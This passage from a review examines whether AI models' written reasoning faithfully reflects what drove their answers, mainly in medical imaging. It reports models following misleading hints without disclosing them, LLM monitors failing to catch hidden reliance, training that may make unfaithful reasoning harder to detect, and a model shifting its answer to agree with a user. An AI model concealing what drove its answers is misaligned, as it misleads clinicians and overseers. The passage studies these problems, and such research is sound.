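A check by two trainee doctors supports this. They didn't know which images had been edited, and they reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. The erasures seemed to work only in colonoscopy, where the doctors reported a finding in 3 of 12 readings, compared with 2 of 12 for healthy images. The nine models detected 96% of the original polyps in colonoscopy images and still reported 45% of the erased ones. This is the best evidence in the study that models report findings that aren't visible, though the doctors checked only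 six of the 83 erased colonoscopy images.

### When does the model settle on an answer?

If a model has chosen its answer before it describes the image, the description may only justify that choice. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) looked for such early commitment in 18 open models, using science questions as well as mathematics and physics questions with diagrams. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to each option after each step of its reasoning. They treated the model as committed from the step at which its preferred option stopped changing, counting its choice before any reasoning as step 0.

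The table shows the average step at which four models committed when they could reason at any length.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ordinary | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning-trained | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, ordinary | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, thinking mode | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Every model except the reasoning-trained Qwen already had at least half of its right answers at step 0. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues conclude that reasoning more often reinforces an early choice than revises it. Some early choices will match the final answer by luck, since most questions had four options. An explanation can also still be true when the model chose its answer early, as Lanham and colleagues pointed out about reasoning in general.

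Their counts of changed answers show that reasoning still corrected many mistakes. The table gives Qwen3-VL-8B's fix and break rates on 436 geometry problems. Here, the rates compare its answer before any reasoning with its answer after the full reasoning. Each problem had two versions, one with the full text and a diagram and the other with everything in the image. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Model | Before | Fix rate | Break rate | After |
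|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and diagram | ordinary | 62.4 | 58.5 | 11.0 | 77.5 |
| | reasoning-trained | 29.1 | 59.9 | 3.9 | 70.4 |
| Image only | ordinary | 35.1 | 51.6 | 30.7 | 57.8 |
| | reasoning-trained | 24.8 | 49.4 | 14.8 | 58.3 |

The reasoning-trained model was close to chance when it had to answer without reasoning, so its initial answers were probably guesses. When the whole problem was in the image, the ordinary model changed nearly three times as many of its right answers to wrong ones, and the difference between its fix rate and break rate fell from 47.5 points to 20.9. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues nevertheless write that ordinary models benefit most from reasoning on image-only problems.

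They also cut the reasoning off after each step and asked for an answer. On the geometry problems, reasoning-trained models became steadily more accurate as more of their reasoning was kept, while the accuracy of ordinary models changed little. On the science questions, accuracy was high after a few steps and then stayed about the same for most models.

### Misleading text next to a sufficient image

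In a further experiment, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues added a misleading text hint to the image-only geometry problems, such as a claim that a Stanford professor had indicated a particular wrong option. They tested four Qwen models, each on problems it had solved in more than half of ten attempts without a hint, so each model could usually solve its problems from the image alone.

The hints still moved answers to the wrong option, the professor's opinion more than the user's. Only one hint, a line of computer code that mentioned the option indirectly, had no consistent effect. The rest of the problem was in the image, so these changes came from the text.

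To test whether a reader could tell from the explanation, the researchers gave the reasoning to another language model, called a monitor. A hint monitor was told the hint and had to decide whether it had influenced the answer. An image monitor wasn't told about the hint and had to decide whether the reasoning was based on the image. The score is the rate at which the monitor detects an influence multiplied by the rate at which it correctly reports none. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

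For ordinary models, the image monitor generally did better. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55°, found that this wasn't an option, and chose the hinted 90° without mentioning the hint. The hint monitor marked the hint as ignored, but the image monitor flagged that the answer didn't follow from the reasoning.

For reasoning-trained models, the hint monitor did better. In one example, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking correctly worked out a length of 2√3 from the diagram, then wrote that the professor had given a different answer and chose the professor's. The hint monitor detected the hint's influence, but the image monitor judged that the answer was based on the image because so much of the reasoning described the diagram.

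Sánchez Villegas and colleagues conclude that long, fluent reasoning can hide a reliance on text. Their example doesn't show this very well, because the reason for the changed answer was explicit in the model's explanation. The image monitor's instructions also included a rule that an answer contradicting the model's own observations counts as not based on the image. A careful human reader would probably have caught this case. Still, GPT-5.4 mini scored about the same as the original monitor in a smaller check, so the difficulty isn't limited to one monitor.

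A clinician is usually in the same position as the image monitor, because nobody says in advance which sentence in a patient's record might mislead the model. The experiment used geometry problems and no human readers, so it doesn't measure how often clinicians would be misled. *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* (Moll, Graf and colleagues, 2026) presents a related test for chest X-rays that changes both text and image, and compares the test's automatic ratings with those of radiologists.

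### Do heatmaps do better?

Visual attribution tries to show which parts of an image influenced an output, usually as a heatmap laid over the image. Most methods don't rely on what the model writes about its reasons. There are four main types:

- Attention-based methods show the model's attention weights for each part of the image.
- Gradient-based methods calculate how strongly the output would respond to small changes in the image or in the model's internal representation of it.
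- Perturbation-based methods cover parts of the image and measure how much the output changes.
- Prompting-based methods ask the model where the evidence is, so their result is another piece of generated text.

To test a heatmap, researchers need to know which region the model really used. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, looked for such cases in three sets of chest X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around the findings. They asked six open models questions such as "Is there evidence of cardiomegaly in the image?" and kept a case only if it passed three checks:

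1. The model answers the original question correctly.
2. Its answer changes when an image editor removes the finding inside the box.
3. Its answer stays the same when the editor changes the area outside the box.

Six models and 6,170 questions gave 37,020 possible cases. Only 1,880 (5.1%) passed with direct answering and 2,060 (5.6%) with step-by-step reasoning, so written reasoning barely changed how often the answer could be traced to the marked finding.

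This doesn't mean that the models ignored the finding in all the other cases, because the editor may have left traces of it or the model may have used another sign outside the box. Xiong and colleagues also kept only films with abnormalities and asked about findings that were there, so the correct answer was always "yes" and a model that answered "yes" every time would get full marks. Gemma3-4B answered 84.7% of the questions from the ImaGenome dataset correctly, but only 3.0% of the questions passed all three checks. MedGemma-4B answered fewer correctly (57.9%), but 19.9% passed.

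For the cases that passed, Xiong and colleagues compared the heatmaps with the experts' boxes using intersection over union (IoU), the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one covers. If the box covers 20% of a film, the heatmap covers 30% and they overlap on 10%, the IoU is 10/40 = 25%. The table shows the average IoU with direct answering, in percent, for five of the 11 existing methods and for their own method, MedFocus.

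| Method | Type | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | gradient | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM | gradient | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Occlusion | perturbation | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Asking for coordinates | prompting | 8.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| Attention rollout | attention | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| MedFocus | perturbation | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Gradient-weighted attention marked almost the whole film on two of the datasets, which is why it looks like the best existing method there. Its maps included at least 99.9% of the area in the boxes, and its IoU nearly equaled the share of the marked area that lay inside the boxes. Highlighting the entire film would therefore give almost the same scores, and none of the 11 methods did better than that on ImaGenome or PadChest-GR.

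A heatmap's score also depends on the cutoff that separates marked from unmarked areas. When Xiong and colleagues tuned the cutoff for three of the methods, those methods' overall scores rose to between 25% and 26%, but highlighting the whole film would score about 26% by the same average.

MedFocus did clearly better overall, at 37.9%. It divides the chest into 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, then blacks out one region or a related group at a time. For each, it adds up how much less likely the words of the model's original output become, and selects the region with the largest total. Blacking out an area of the same size elsewhere had much less effect, so covering part of the image doesn't alone explain the result.

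The method works best for large regions. Its list of regions comes from ImaGenome, the dataset on which it scored highest. It scored only slightly higher than occlusion on VinDr-CXR, where the boxes are small. A small pneumothorax would be hard to locate if the smallest region available were "left lung".

MedFocus also reports when no region seems to matter, which happened less often when models reasoned step by step. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes models use anatomical evidence more consistently. But the method adds up the drops in every word's probability when a region is blacked out, so a long output can reach the threshold through many tiny changes. If each word becomes 1% less likely, the probability of a 100-word output falls by 63%, while that of a one-word answer falls by only 1%, which is too little to reach the threshold.

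Even an accurate heatmap shows only the location of the evidence. A chest drain may lie close to the edge of a collapsed lung, so a bright patch there could mean that the model used the drain, the pleural line or both. Someone would have to erase each separately to find out.

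## Can prompting, training or design make explanations more faithful?

A remedy for unfaithful explanations can improve a model's answers, make its explanations disclose more of what influenced it, or make them more accurate about what drove the answers. Each of these can happen without the others. Suppose a referral letter wrongly suggests a pneumothorax, and a model gives that diagnosis without mentioning the letter. If a new prompt makes the model ignore the letter and give the right diagnosis, the answer improves. If the model still diagnoses a pneumothorax but its explanation now mentions the letter's suggestion, the explanation discloses more. If the explanation attributes the diagnosis to the letter, it is faithful, although the diagnosis is still wrong.

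### Prompting for evidence and disclosure

Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested whether models that mention cues more often also follow them less often. They used 50 pictures of polygons on which Qwen2.5-VL-7B had named the right colour without a cue. They first gave each picture a mark that pointed to a wrong option, and then added a sentence to the prompt that pointed to the same option. The table shows the results.

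| | Mark only | Mark and sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the cue and mentioned one | 4 | 43 |
| Followed the cue and mentioned none | 40 | 6 |
| Resisted the cue and mentioned one | 3 | 0 |
| Resisted the cue and mentioned none | 3 | 1 |

Unacknowledged errors fell from 40 to 6, which looks like progress. But the model followed the cues on 49 pictures instead of 44. The share of unacknowledged errors depends on two quantities:

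unacknowledged errors = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − acknowledgment rate)

This is 44/50 × (1 − 4/44) = 80% with the mark alone and 49/50 × (1 − 43/49) = 12% with both cues. The figure can fall because the model follows fewer cues or because it mentions more of those it follows, so researchers need to count both. They also need to use the same cases, since otherwise a drop could mean that the second set of pictures was easier.

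The added sentence was a second cue towards the wrong answer and was easier to mention than a mark, so the experiment doesn't show that mentioning a cue makes a model more likely to follow it. The rise from 44 to 49 is not statistically significant after correction for all the study's comparisons. Still, the large drop in unacknowledged errors clearly didn't happen because the model resisted the cues better. Two of three other models showed the same pattern on polygons. On recoloured photographs, all four models followed the cues more often and made more unacknowledged errors when the sentence was added.

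In another test, the cue sentence came from an earlier annotator, with a warning that it might be incorrect. Unacknowledged errors fell from 39 to 5 of 49, but the model still followed the cue 43 times.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues also tried an evidence-first prompt, in which they asked the model to give its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues. On 40 polygon pictures with both cues, no errors went unacknowledged, down from six, but 39 of the 40 answers were still wrong. On 65 recoloured photographs, the model followed the cues 62 times, up from 54, and at least 13 more of its errors went unacknowledged. Across 12 combinations of model and task, the prompt increased errors in seven and reduced them in three.

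The study counted any explicit mention of a cue as an acknowledgment, even if the model claimed to reject the cue. A model could write that a mark points to red, add that it can see for itself that the polygon is red, and still be counted as acknowledging the mark. So although the evidence-first prompt produced fuller disclosure on polygons, the results don't show whether the explanations were more faithful.

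Supplying better reasoning improved answers, but apparently because the correct answer came with it. On 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 3 right when it continued from its own misled reasoning and 30 right when it continued from reasoning it had written without cues. It got 38 right when given only the answer from the attempt without cues, and 1 right when given the reasoning from that attempt without the answer.

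### Does self-reflection make an explanation more faithful?

Few experiments have directly tested whether explanations can be made more faithful, since most studies of self-reflection measure whether the answers improve. One exception is *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, in which Wang and Atanasova (2025) gave four small open models 3,000 text-only questions about common sense and logic, and had each model explain its answer afterwards.

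Their test worked like a cue test, with an ordinary adjective or adverb inserted into the question as the cue. For instance, they changed "a dog" to "a muddy dog". If this changed the answer and the explanation didn't contain the new word, they counted the explanation as unfaithful. The model then revised its explanation three times while its answer stayed fixed. The table shows the average results.

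| Explanation | Unfaithful (%) |
|---|---|
| First explanation | 54.8 |
| Most typical of 20 explanations | 49.7 |
| Revised after the model's own written critique | 47.6 |
| Revised with five words the model rated as important | 37.2 |
| Revised with the five words that received most attention | 36.0 |

The written critique is closest to ordinary self-reflection prompting. It lowered the rate by seven points, only about two more than picking a typical explanation from 20 attempts. The lists of important words lowered it much more, but the test is biased towards them. An explanation that repeated the entire question would get a perfect score, because it would contain every inserted word. A list of words from the question encourages the model to repeat more of the question, and the revised explanations were also longer.

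A fairer test would include inserted words that did not change the answer. If the revised explanations mentioned those words just as often, the model would only have learned to quote more of the question. The results are good evidence that the revised explanations disclose more, but they only weakly support the claim that they are more faithful.

Wang and Atanasova argue that a model is best placed to assess its own explanation because only the model has access to its internal reasoning. But having access to that reasoning doesn't mean a model can report it. In the addition example from Lindsey and colleagues, the model described the method taught in schools when it had used a different one.

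A model can review an explanation by comparing it with the question, the image and the answer. This can reveal contradictions, but removing them can hide the real cause of the answer. Suppose a model diagnoses a pneumothorax because the image shows a chest drain. It writes that a drain is present and that the edges of the lungs look normal, which doesn't fit the diagnosis. On review, it removes the contradiction by replacing the normal lung edges with a faint pleural line. The explanation is now more coherent, but it cites a finding that played no part in the answer and no longer contains the contradiction that might have made a radiologist suspicious.

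Checking each statement against the image can prevent some invented findings. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) used a detector to flag the first false statement about the image in a model's reasoning. The model rewrote that statement, in up to three attempts, and continued from there. The table shows results on a visual perception test for ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for reasoning.

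| Detector | False statements about the image (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 35.0 |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1 | 32.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7 | 39.7 |

The model removed few false statements when it checked itself, but most of them when a stronger model checked it. Claude 4 Sonnet counted the false statements, and it may agree with the Claude detector more than a human would. With the Qwen detector, the descriptions became much more accurate but the answers became slightly worse. Uppaal and colleagues call their measure visual faithfulness, but it only shows whether a statement is true of the image, and a true statement about a pleural line can still be irrelevant to the diagnosis.

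Prompting models to reflect more fully may improve the answers themselves. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that reasoning-trained models mostly monitor their work only shallowly after answering, and that prompting a fuller reflection corrected 69.3% of cases in which self-correction had previously failed. All of these cases started with a wrong answer, so the figure doesn't account for any right answers that the same prompt might make wrong.

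### Tying reasoning to marked regions

Training can go further than prompting, because it can show a model which part of an image each step should describe. Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *S-Chain*, built a dataset for this from about 12,000 brain MRI images of 64 people. Three doctors prepared the annotations, and a model learns to write them as four steps:

1. It gives the coordinates of boxes around the relevant regions.
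2. It describes the abnormalities in them, such as a shrunken hippocampus.
3. It grades them on standard scales.
4. It diagnoses no dementia, mild dementia or moderate dementia.

They also added a regularisation term, which is an extra penalty during training. The model represents its written description and each patch of the image as lists of numbers, and the penalty compares them:

penalty = max(0, m + average similarity to patches outside the boxes − average similarity to patches inside)

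Here m is a margin. If m is 0.2 and the similarity is 0.4 outside and 0.5 inside, the penalty is 0.1, and it falls to zero if the similarity inside rises to 0.6. A second term pushes descriptions of different diagnoses apart and pulls those of the same diagnosis together.

The table shows the accuracy of ExGra-Med, a medical vision-language model, after different kinds of training.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
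|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 49.4 |
| Descriptions, grades and diagnosis, without boxes | 44.4 |
| All four steps, with boxes from other images | 55.4 |
| All four steps, with the correct boxes | 60.4 |
| The same, with the two extra terms | 62.5 |

The four-step training produced a clear gain. The extra terms added 2.1 percentage points, or about 32 of the 1,542 test images. Those images come from only nine patients, so one or two patients could account for the difference.

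Boxes from other images added 11 points over no boxes, and the correct boxes added only five more, although Le-Duc and colleagues conclude that accurate boxes are critical. Some of the wrong boxes may have been roughly right, since brains look similar from one image to the next. If they weren't, much of the gain came from something other than the location of the abnormality.

Other tests suggest that the model made little use of the boxes it wrote. Its boxes overlapped with the doctors' by only 25% on average, and giving it the correct coordinates raised accuracy by two points. Adding the correct descriptions raised accuracy to 99%. The diagnosis therefore depended heavily on the description, though a doctor's description of severe shrinkage comes close to stating the diagnosis. With the regions highlighted on the image instead of given as text coordinates, accuracy was 73%.

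The regularisation term measures agreement between the description and the region, so a model could reduce the penalty without basing its diagnosis on that region. To test whether the diagnosis depends on it, researchers would need to erase the region and compare the effect with that of erasing a similar area elsewhere, as Gurram did with polyps and tumours.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

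Reinforcement learning often makes models acknowledge cues more, but rewarding only correct answers can make them rely less on images. *Beyond Accuracy: Evaluating Visual Grounding in Multimodal Medical Reasoning* (Zafar et al., 2026) found that such training raised accuracy on medical questions while making the answers less sensitive to the image. After training on text alone, a model did better on one benchmark with mismatched images than with the right ones. Zafar and colleagues later built a training signal from pairs of similar images with different correct answers, so a model must use the images to tell the two cases apart.

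Other projects from 2026 add a reward for the reasoning. In *GRACE* (2026), rewarding a small text model only for correct answers lowered the share of its reasoning steps that were faithful to the source text, from 67.7% to 63.6%. Adding a reward for each faithful step reversed the decline and also improved the answers.

*Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for questions about where objects are in photographs. One model judged whether the reasoning led to the answer, and another checked each sentence against the image. Whenever the average score on either measure fell below a set threshold, training gave that measure more weight. After training, reasoning contradicted the answer in 1.7% of cases, down from 24.5%. Visual grounding scores rose by 13%, and accuracy improved slightly.

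Rewarding consistency can make unfaithful reasoning harder to detect. In one example, a model trained only for accuracy reasoned towards "lamp" but correctly answered "box", so a reader could see that something other than the stated reasoning had produced the answer. After training with the consistency reward, the reasoning supported "box". The model may have learned to base its answer on its reasoning, or to write reasoning that fits an answer it reaches in some other way. Both earn the same consistency reward, but in the second case the training has removed a mismatch that readers could have noticed. Editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes would help distinguish the two.

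The causal consistency reward in *When Models Learn to Ask Why* (2026), a medical training method, scores whether each reasoning step fits logically with the next, so it measures only coherence. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) comes closer to measuring cause. It masks the relevant part of an image, finds the words in the response whose probabilities change, and rewards the model for attending to the image at those words when its answer is correct. The masking identifies words that depend on the image, but the reward relies on attention, which is an imperfect measure of the image's influence.

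Models that zoom in on an image as they reason pose the same problem. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, replaced the enlarged crops in two models' reasoning with crops of the wrong area. Accuracy barely changed, but it fell much more when they inserted mistakes into the reasoning text. The models still had the original image, so they may not have needed the crops. Even so, readers could not assume that a crop of the right area had decided the answer.

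Liu and colleagues blame a training reward that encouraged models to include crops whether or not they were useful. Their alternative rewards crops that are as small as possible and that let another model answer the question from the crop alone. This ensures that a crop contains enough evidence, but the model that produced it may still ignore it.

### Training a model to report its cues

The most direct approach is to reward explanations that pass a faithfulness test. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with text-only questions that had two options:

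1. The model answers a question with a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and again without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the reasoning and the answer. It predicts what the first model answered without the cue.
3. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. If it is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence correctly.
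4. Training makes the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely.

On logic questions, this raised the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detected from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The false alarms matter because a model could otherwise succeed by blaming a cue every time. Hase and Potts therefore combine the two rates in one score:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

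A model that always claims to have followed a cue scores zero, because it never identifies an answer as uninfluenced by the cue. By contrast, the word-matching test that Wang and Atanasova used does not penalize mentioning too much.

The method did not aim to improve answers, and accuracy usually changed by only one or two points. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted her opinion in its reasoning, but justified the answer "no" only by arguing that eating the donut was a minor matter. After training, it still answered "no", but its explanation was now faithful about the influence of her opinion. It wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer "yes", but then added "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective".

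A large Qwen model did better when the prompt explained exactly how the test worked, but training beat the best prompt by 25 points on the combined score. More reasoning effort made little difference for gpt-oss-120b.

Training a smaller model on general academic questions also raised its score by 28 to 47 points on three other tests, including the medical test MedQA. This is the best evidence so far that training can make explanations more faithful, but the cues were planted sentences and there were no images. Training on cues that argue against an option raised the score only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues that favour one. A referral letter that calls a pneumothorax unlikely argues against an option in this way.

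Hase and Potts also trained models on varied related questions instead of cues. The simulator's predictions improved by only about two points, and in two of four datasets the improvement came from changed answers rather than changed explanations. Learning to report planted cues did not transfer to these questions, so a model may reliably report a professor's opinion and still explain poorly how it weighs ordinary evidence.

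### Models that show the weight of each input

Another option is to build a model whose structure shows what it relies on, so that nobody has to trust written reasoning. *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (Hooman, Larson and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model for intensive care patients. The model writes no explanations. It predicts death and 25 types of illness from chest X-rays, clinical notes, and a record of measurements such as vital signs.

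The information travels along ten separate routes. Three carry a single input, six carry one input updated with information from another, and one combines all three. For each patient and illness, the model adds up what the routes carry:

total = Σ Rᵣ × αᵣ × eᵣ

For route r, eᵣ is the list of numbers it carries, αᵣ is how active the route is for this patient, and Rᵣ is the share the model gives it for this illness. The shares add up to 1. A clinician would see the weight Rᵣ × αᵣ.

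The design didn't reduce accuracy. The model's AUC was 0.80 for predicting death, compared with 0.77 for the best alternative, and 0.78 versus 0.75 for the illnesses. The weights are also part of the calculation, which we can't assume about written reasoning.

A route's weight may not show how much the route contributed to a prediction. A route with a weight of 0.4 may contribute less than one with a weight of 0.1 if the numbers it carries are much smaller. When a route mixes inputs, its weight also doesn't show which of them supplied the useful information.

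Hooman and colleagues tested the weights by removing one input at a time and rescaling the weights of the remaining routes. The table shows F1 scores for three groups of illnesses.

| Illnesses | All inputs | Without X-rays | Without notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Metabolic | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Cerebrovascular (such as stroke) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

The respiratory and metabolic results make clinical sense, since lung disease shows on a chest X-ray and diabetes shows in blood tests. For cerebrovascular disease, the model put 40% of its weight on a route that updates the X-ray with information from the notes. Removing the X-rays lowered the score by only 1.6%, while removing the notes lowered it by 80.3%, so the 40% weight could mislead a clinician into thinking the X-ray was important. A chest X-ray doesn't show the brain, so the route was probably carrying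 information from the notes, which may simply mention a stroke. Hooman and colleagues suspect that the model used keywords as a shortcut.

They still take the removal tests as confirmation that the weights reflect what the model relies on. The cerebrovascular case is a clear exception, which they found only because they ran the removal test as well as reading the weights.

The removal test also has a weakness, because predictions may get worse for reasons other than the missing information. With the measurements alone, the model predicted death with an AUC of 0.76. Adding the notes lowered this to 0.74, and adding the X-rays instead lowered it to 0.70, although all three inputs together gave 0.80. Extra information shouldn't make predictions worse, so part of the drop from removing an input probably comes from forcing the model to work with a combination of inputs it never trained on. Training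 a new model without the missing input would avoid this, but the new model might rely on different evidence from the one in use.

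## What may a clinician, hospital or regulator conclude from a model's explanation?

Suppose a model is given a chest X-ray and a referral letter, diagnoses a pneumothorax, and cites a pleural line at the top of the left lung. A radiologist can look for the line, or treat an odd explanation as a warning that the diagnosis may be wrong. A hospital may want to know whether the line led to the diagnosis, and a regulator may want to know how the model will perform on other patients. Only some of these four uses require the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it shows what led the model to its diagnosis.

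| Use | Must the explanation be faithful? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Checking claims against the film or record | No | Specific claims that a reader can check |
| Catching wrong answers | No | Flaws that are more common when the answer is wrong |
| Learning what drove the answer | Yes | Tests that change the evidence or the reasoning |
| Predicting failure in new patients | Yes, and it must include every important influence | The same tests, or accuracy results from similar patients |

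If the radiologist finds it, the line supports the diagnosis regardless of how the model reached its answer. But the explanation directs the radiologist only to what it mentions.

Using explanations to catch errors is harder. Suppose the assistant is right on 90 of 100 films, and its explanations cite a finding that isn't on the film in 4 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones. Then 4 of the 13 answers with a false finding are wrong, or 31%. Of the 87 answers without one, 6 are still wrong, or 7%, compared with 10% of all answers. A false finding is therefore a good reason to look at the film again, but the absence of one provides little reassurance.

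An unfaithful explanation can do harm in the last two uses. If a hospital believes that the assistant relies on pleural lines when it actually relies on chest drains, the hospital will expect it to recognise untreated patients, but the assistant will miss them because they have no drain.

### Is stated reasoning an explanation?

*Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025), a review of medical language models, defines reasoning behaviour as the flow of logic that leads to a conclusion, and equates understanding it with explainable AI. Sim and Chen argue that when a model gives reasons, clinicians can resolve disagreements between the model and an expert. Clinicians can do this if they can check the reasons, but the reasons explain the model's conclusion only if the written steps are the ones that led to it. Sim and Chen note that models can write incorrect steps, which is a different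 problem from writing steps that had no effect on the answer.

Barez and colleagues argue that a model's stated reasoning is not enough to explain its answer unless someone has verified that reasoning. They ask researchers who claim that stated reasoning makes a model interpretable to test its faithfulness and report the results with the claim. They still consider stated reasoning useful for communication and monitoring.

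To find out how often researchers skip this verification, they collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mention chain-of-thought reasoning. GPT-4o used excerpts to assign each paper to one of five levels. The bottom three are for papers that make no claim about interpretability, mention it only in passing, or present the reasoning to users as an explanation without building on it. The top two are for papers whose method or safety argument would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful, such as a method that diagnoses a model's errors by reading its reasoning. The top two levels contained 217 papers (21.7%), including 14 of 35 in medicine, 14 of 37 on autonomous robots, and 3 of 13 in law and finance.

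The medical figure is a share of papers about chain-of-thought reasoning, so it doesn't apply to medical AI research in general. With only 35 papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 56%. Barez and colleagues manually checked papers in these three fields to avoid counting papers wrongly, but this wouldn't find papers GPT-4o had missed. The count does show the practice was common in mid-2025, with no decline in the monthly figures.

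One objection that Barez and colleagues answer is that an unfaithful explanation can still help a doctor. A model might copy a diagnosis from a similar case in its training data and justify it with textbook knowledge, which the doctor could then use to check the diagnosis. They reply that such explanations may lead to too much trust and hide systematic errors. Both points can be true, because an explanation can help a doctor check one patient's diagnosis and still hide errors that recur across many patients.

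Another objection is that people also rationalise their decisions, so it is unfair to expect more of models. Barez and colleagues reply that people's accounts can be cross-examined against documents, that training can teach models to conceal their objectives, and that researchers may inspect a model's internals in ways they may not inspect a person's mind. The first reply is weak in medicine, since a clinician can also check a model's claims against the patient's record. The third doesn't help a hospital that uses a closed commercial model.

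Medical authorities license doctors on the basis of exams and supervised practice, rather than how convincing their explanations are. This suggests that hospitals should judge models mainly by their results.

### Accuracy in place of explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that reliable evidence of a model's accuracy should matter more than an account of how it works. Doctors similarly prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience showed that it did. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that current explanation methods can't establish whether an individual decision is sound, and recommended thorough validation instead.

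A test measures a model's accuracy only for the kinds of patients it includes. The classifier that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied did worse on patients without a chest drain, but its overall score did not show this. Someone had to suspect that drains mattered before anyone could discover the problem. A faithful explanation that named the drain would have suggested testing the classifier on patients without drains. An unfaithful explanation that named the pleural line might have led the hospital to think no such test was necessary. Validated accuracy should still come first, but faithful explanations can help a hospital decide which patients to validate on.

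*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately ten commercial models diagnosed real patients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. The models received patients' notes, laboratory results, scans and radiology reports. Panels of two specialists established reference diagnoses for 300 cases. A jury of three language models then scored the models' diagnoses and those the ward had recorded, using a scale from 1 to 5 that combined diagnosis, alternatives considered and patient safety. The models' average scores ranged from 2.87 to 3.35, compared with 2.50 for the ward.

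These are good results for the models, though 10% to 18% of their outputs still scored low enough to suggest probable serious harm, compared with about 22% for the ward. Some of these low scores may reflect mistakes by the specialists. When more senior panels reviewed 20 cases on which the models and specialists disagreed most, nine of the ten models scored higher than the specialists. Because the cases were chosen for their disagreement, they can't show how often specialists are wrong overall.

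### Does good reasoning rule out pattern matching?

Bassett and colleagues also used the quality of the models' written reasoning as a proxy for interpretability. The jury scored each diagnosis and its reasoning separately. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 and never differed by three or more points. Bassett and colleagues conclude that this "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis".

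A correlation between correct diagnoses and high reasoning scores doesn't show that the reasoning led to the diagnoses, because a model that matched patterns and then wrote a justification could produce the same correlation. Suppose a model copies each diagnosis from a similar case in its training data and then adds a textbook argument, which plays no part in the diagnosis. It is right on 60 of 100 cases. If the jury gives high reasoning scores to 56 of the 60 right answers and 3 of the 40 wrong ones, and low scores to the rest, the correlation is also 0.85.

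The scoring method makes this more likely. Bassett and colleagues write that, to score well, reasoning had to refer to relevant patient data and closely match the specialists' reasoning. The jury could check neither, because it saw only the model's output and the reference standard, not the patient's notes or the specialists' reasoning. It could judge whether an argument fitted the correct diagnosis, but nearly all arguments for that diagnosis would fit it.

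Scorers with access to the notes could at least identify invented findings. Comparing reasoning scores only among correct diagnoses would also remove much of the correlation that comes from the diagnosis itself. But researchers would have to change the evidence to find out what the diagnoses depended on.

In the study's first run, the models accidentally received the radiology reports as images of 128 by 128 pixels, too small for a person to read. Bassett and colleagues then repeated the run with readable reports. This raised the overall score by an average of 0.16 points across seven models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.37 and Claude Opus 4.1 gained nothing. The models had the scans both times, so most of them evidently got useful information from the reports. If such a model's explanation states that a scan shows a mass, that finding may have come from the radiologist's report. The comparison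 between the two runs is better evidence about what drove the diagnoses than the 0.85 correlation.

### A rubric for written clinical reasoning

A more careful way to score reasoning is the rubric that Jiang and colleagues proposed in September 2026. It has seven domains:

- factual accuracy
- the quality of the reasoning process
- diagnostic reasoning
- reasoning about time, such as trends in test results
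- the handling of uncertainty
- clinical safety
- communication

Raters give scores from 1 to 5, and each score has a description. A response gets 1 for factual accuracy if it contains a false statement that could directly harm the patient. To get 5, it must support its claims about the patient with the available evidence, and separate documented findings from inferences where confusing them would matter.

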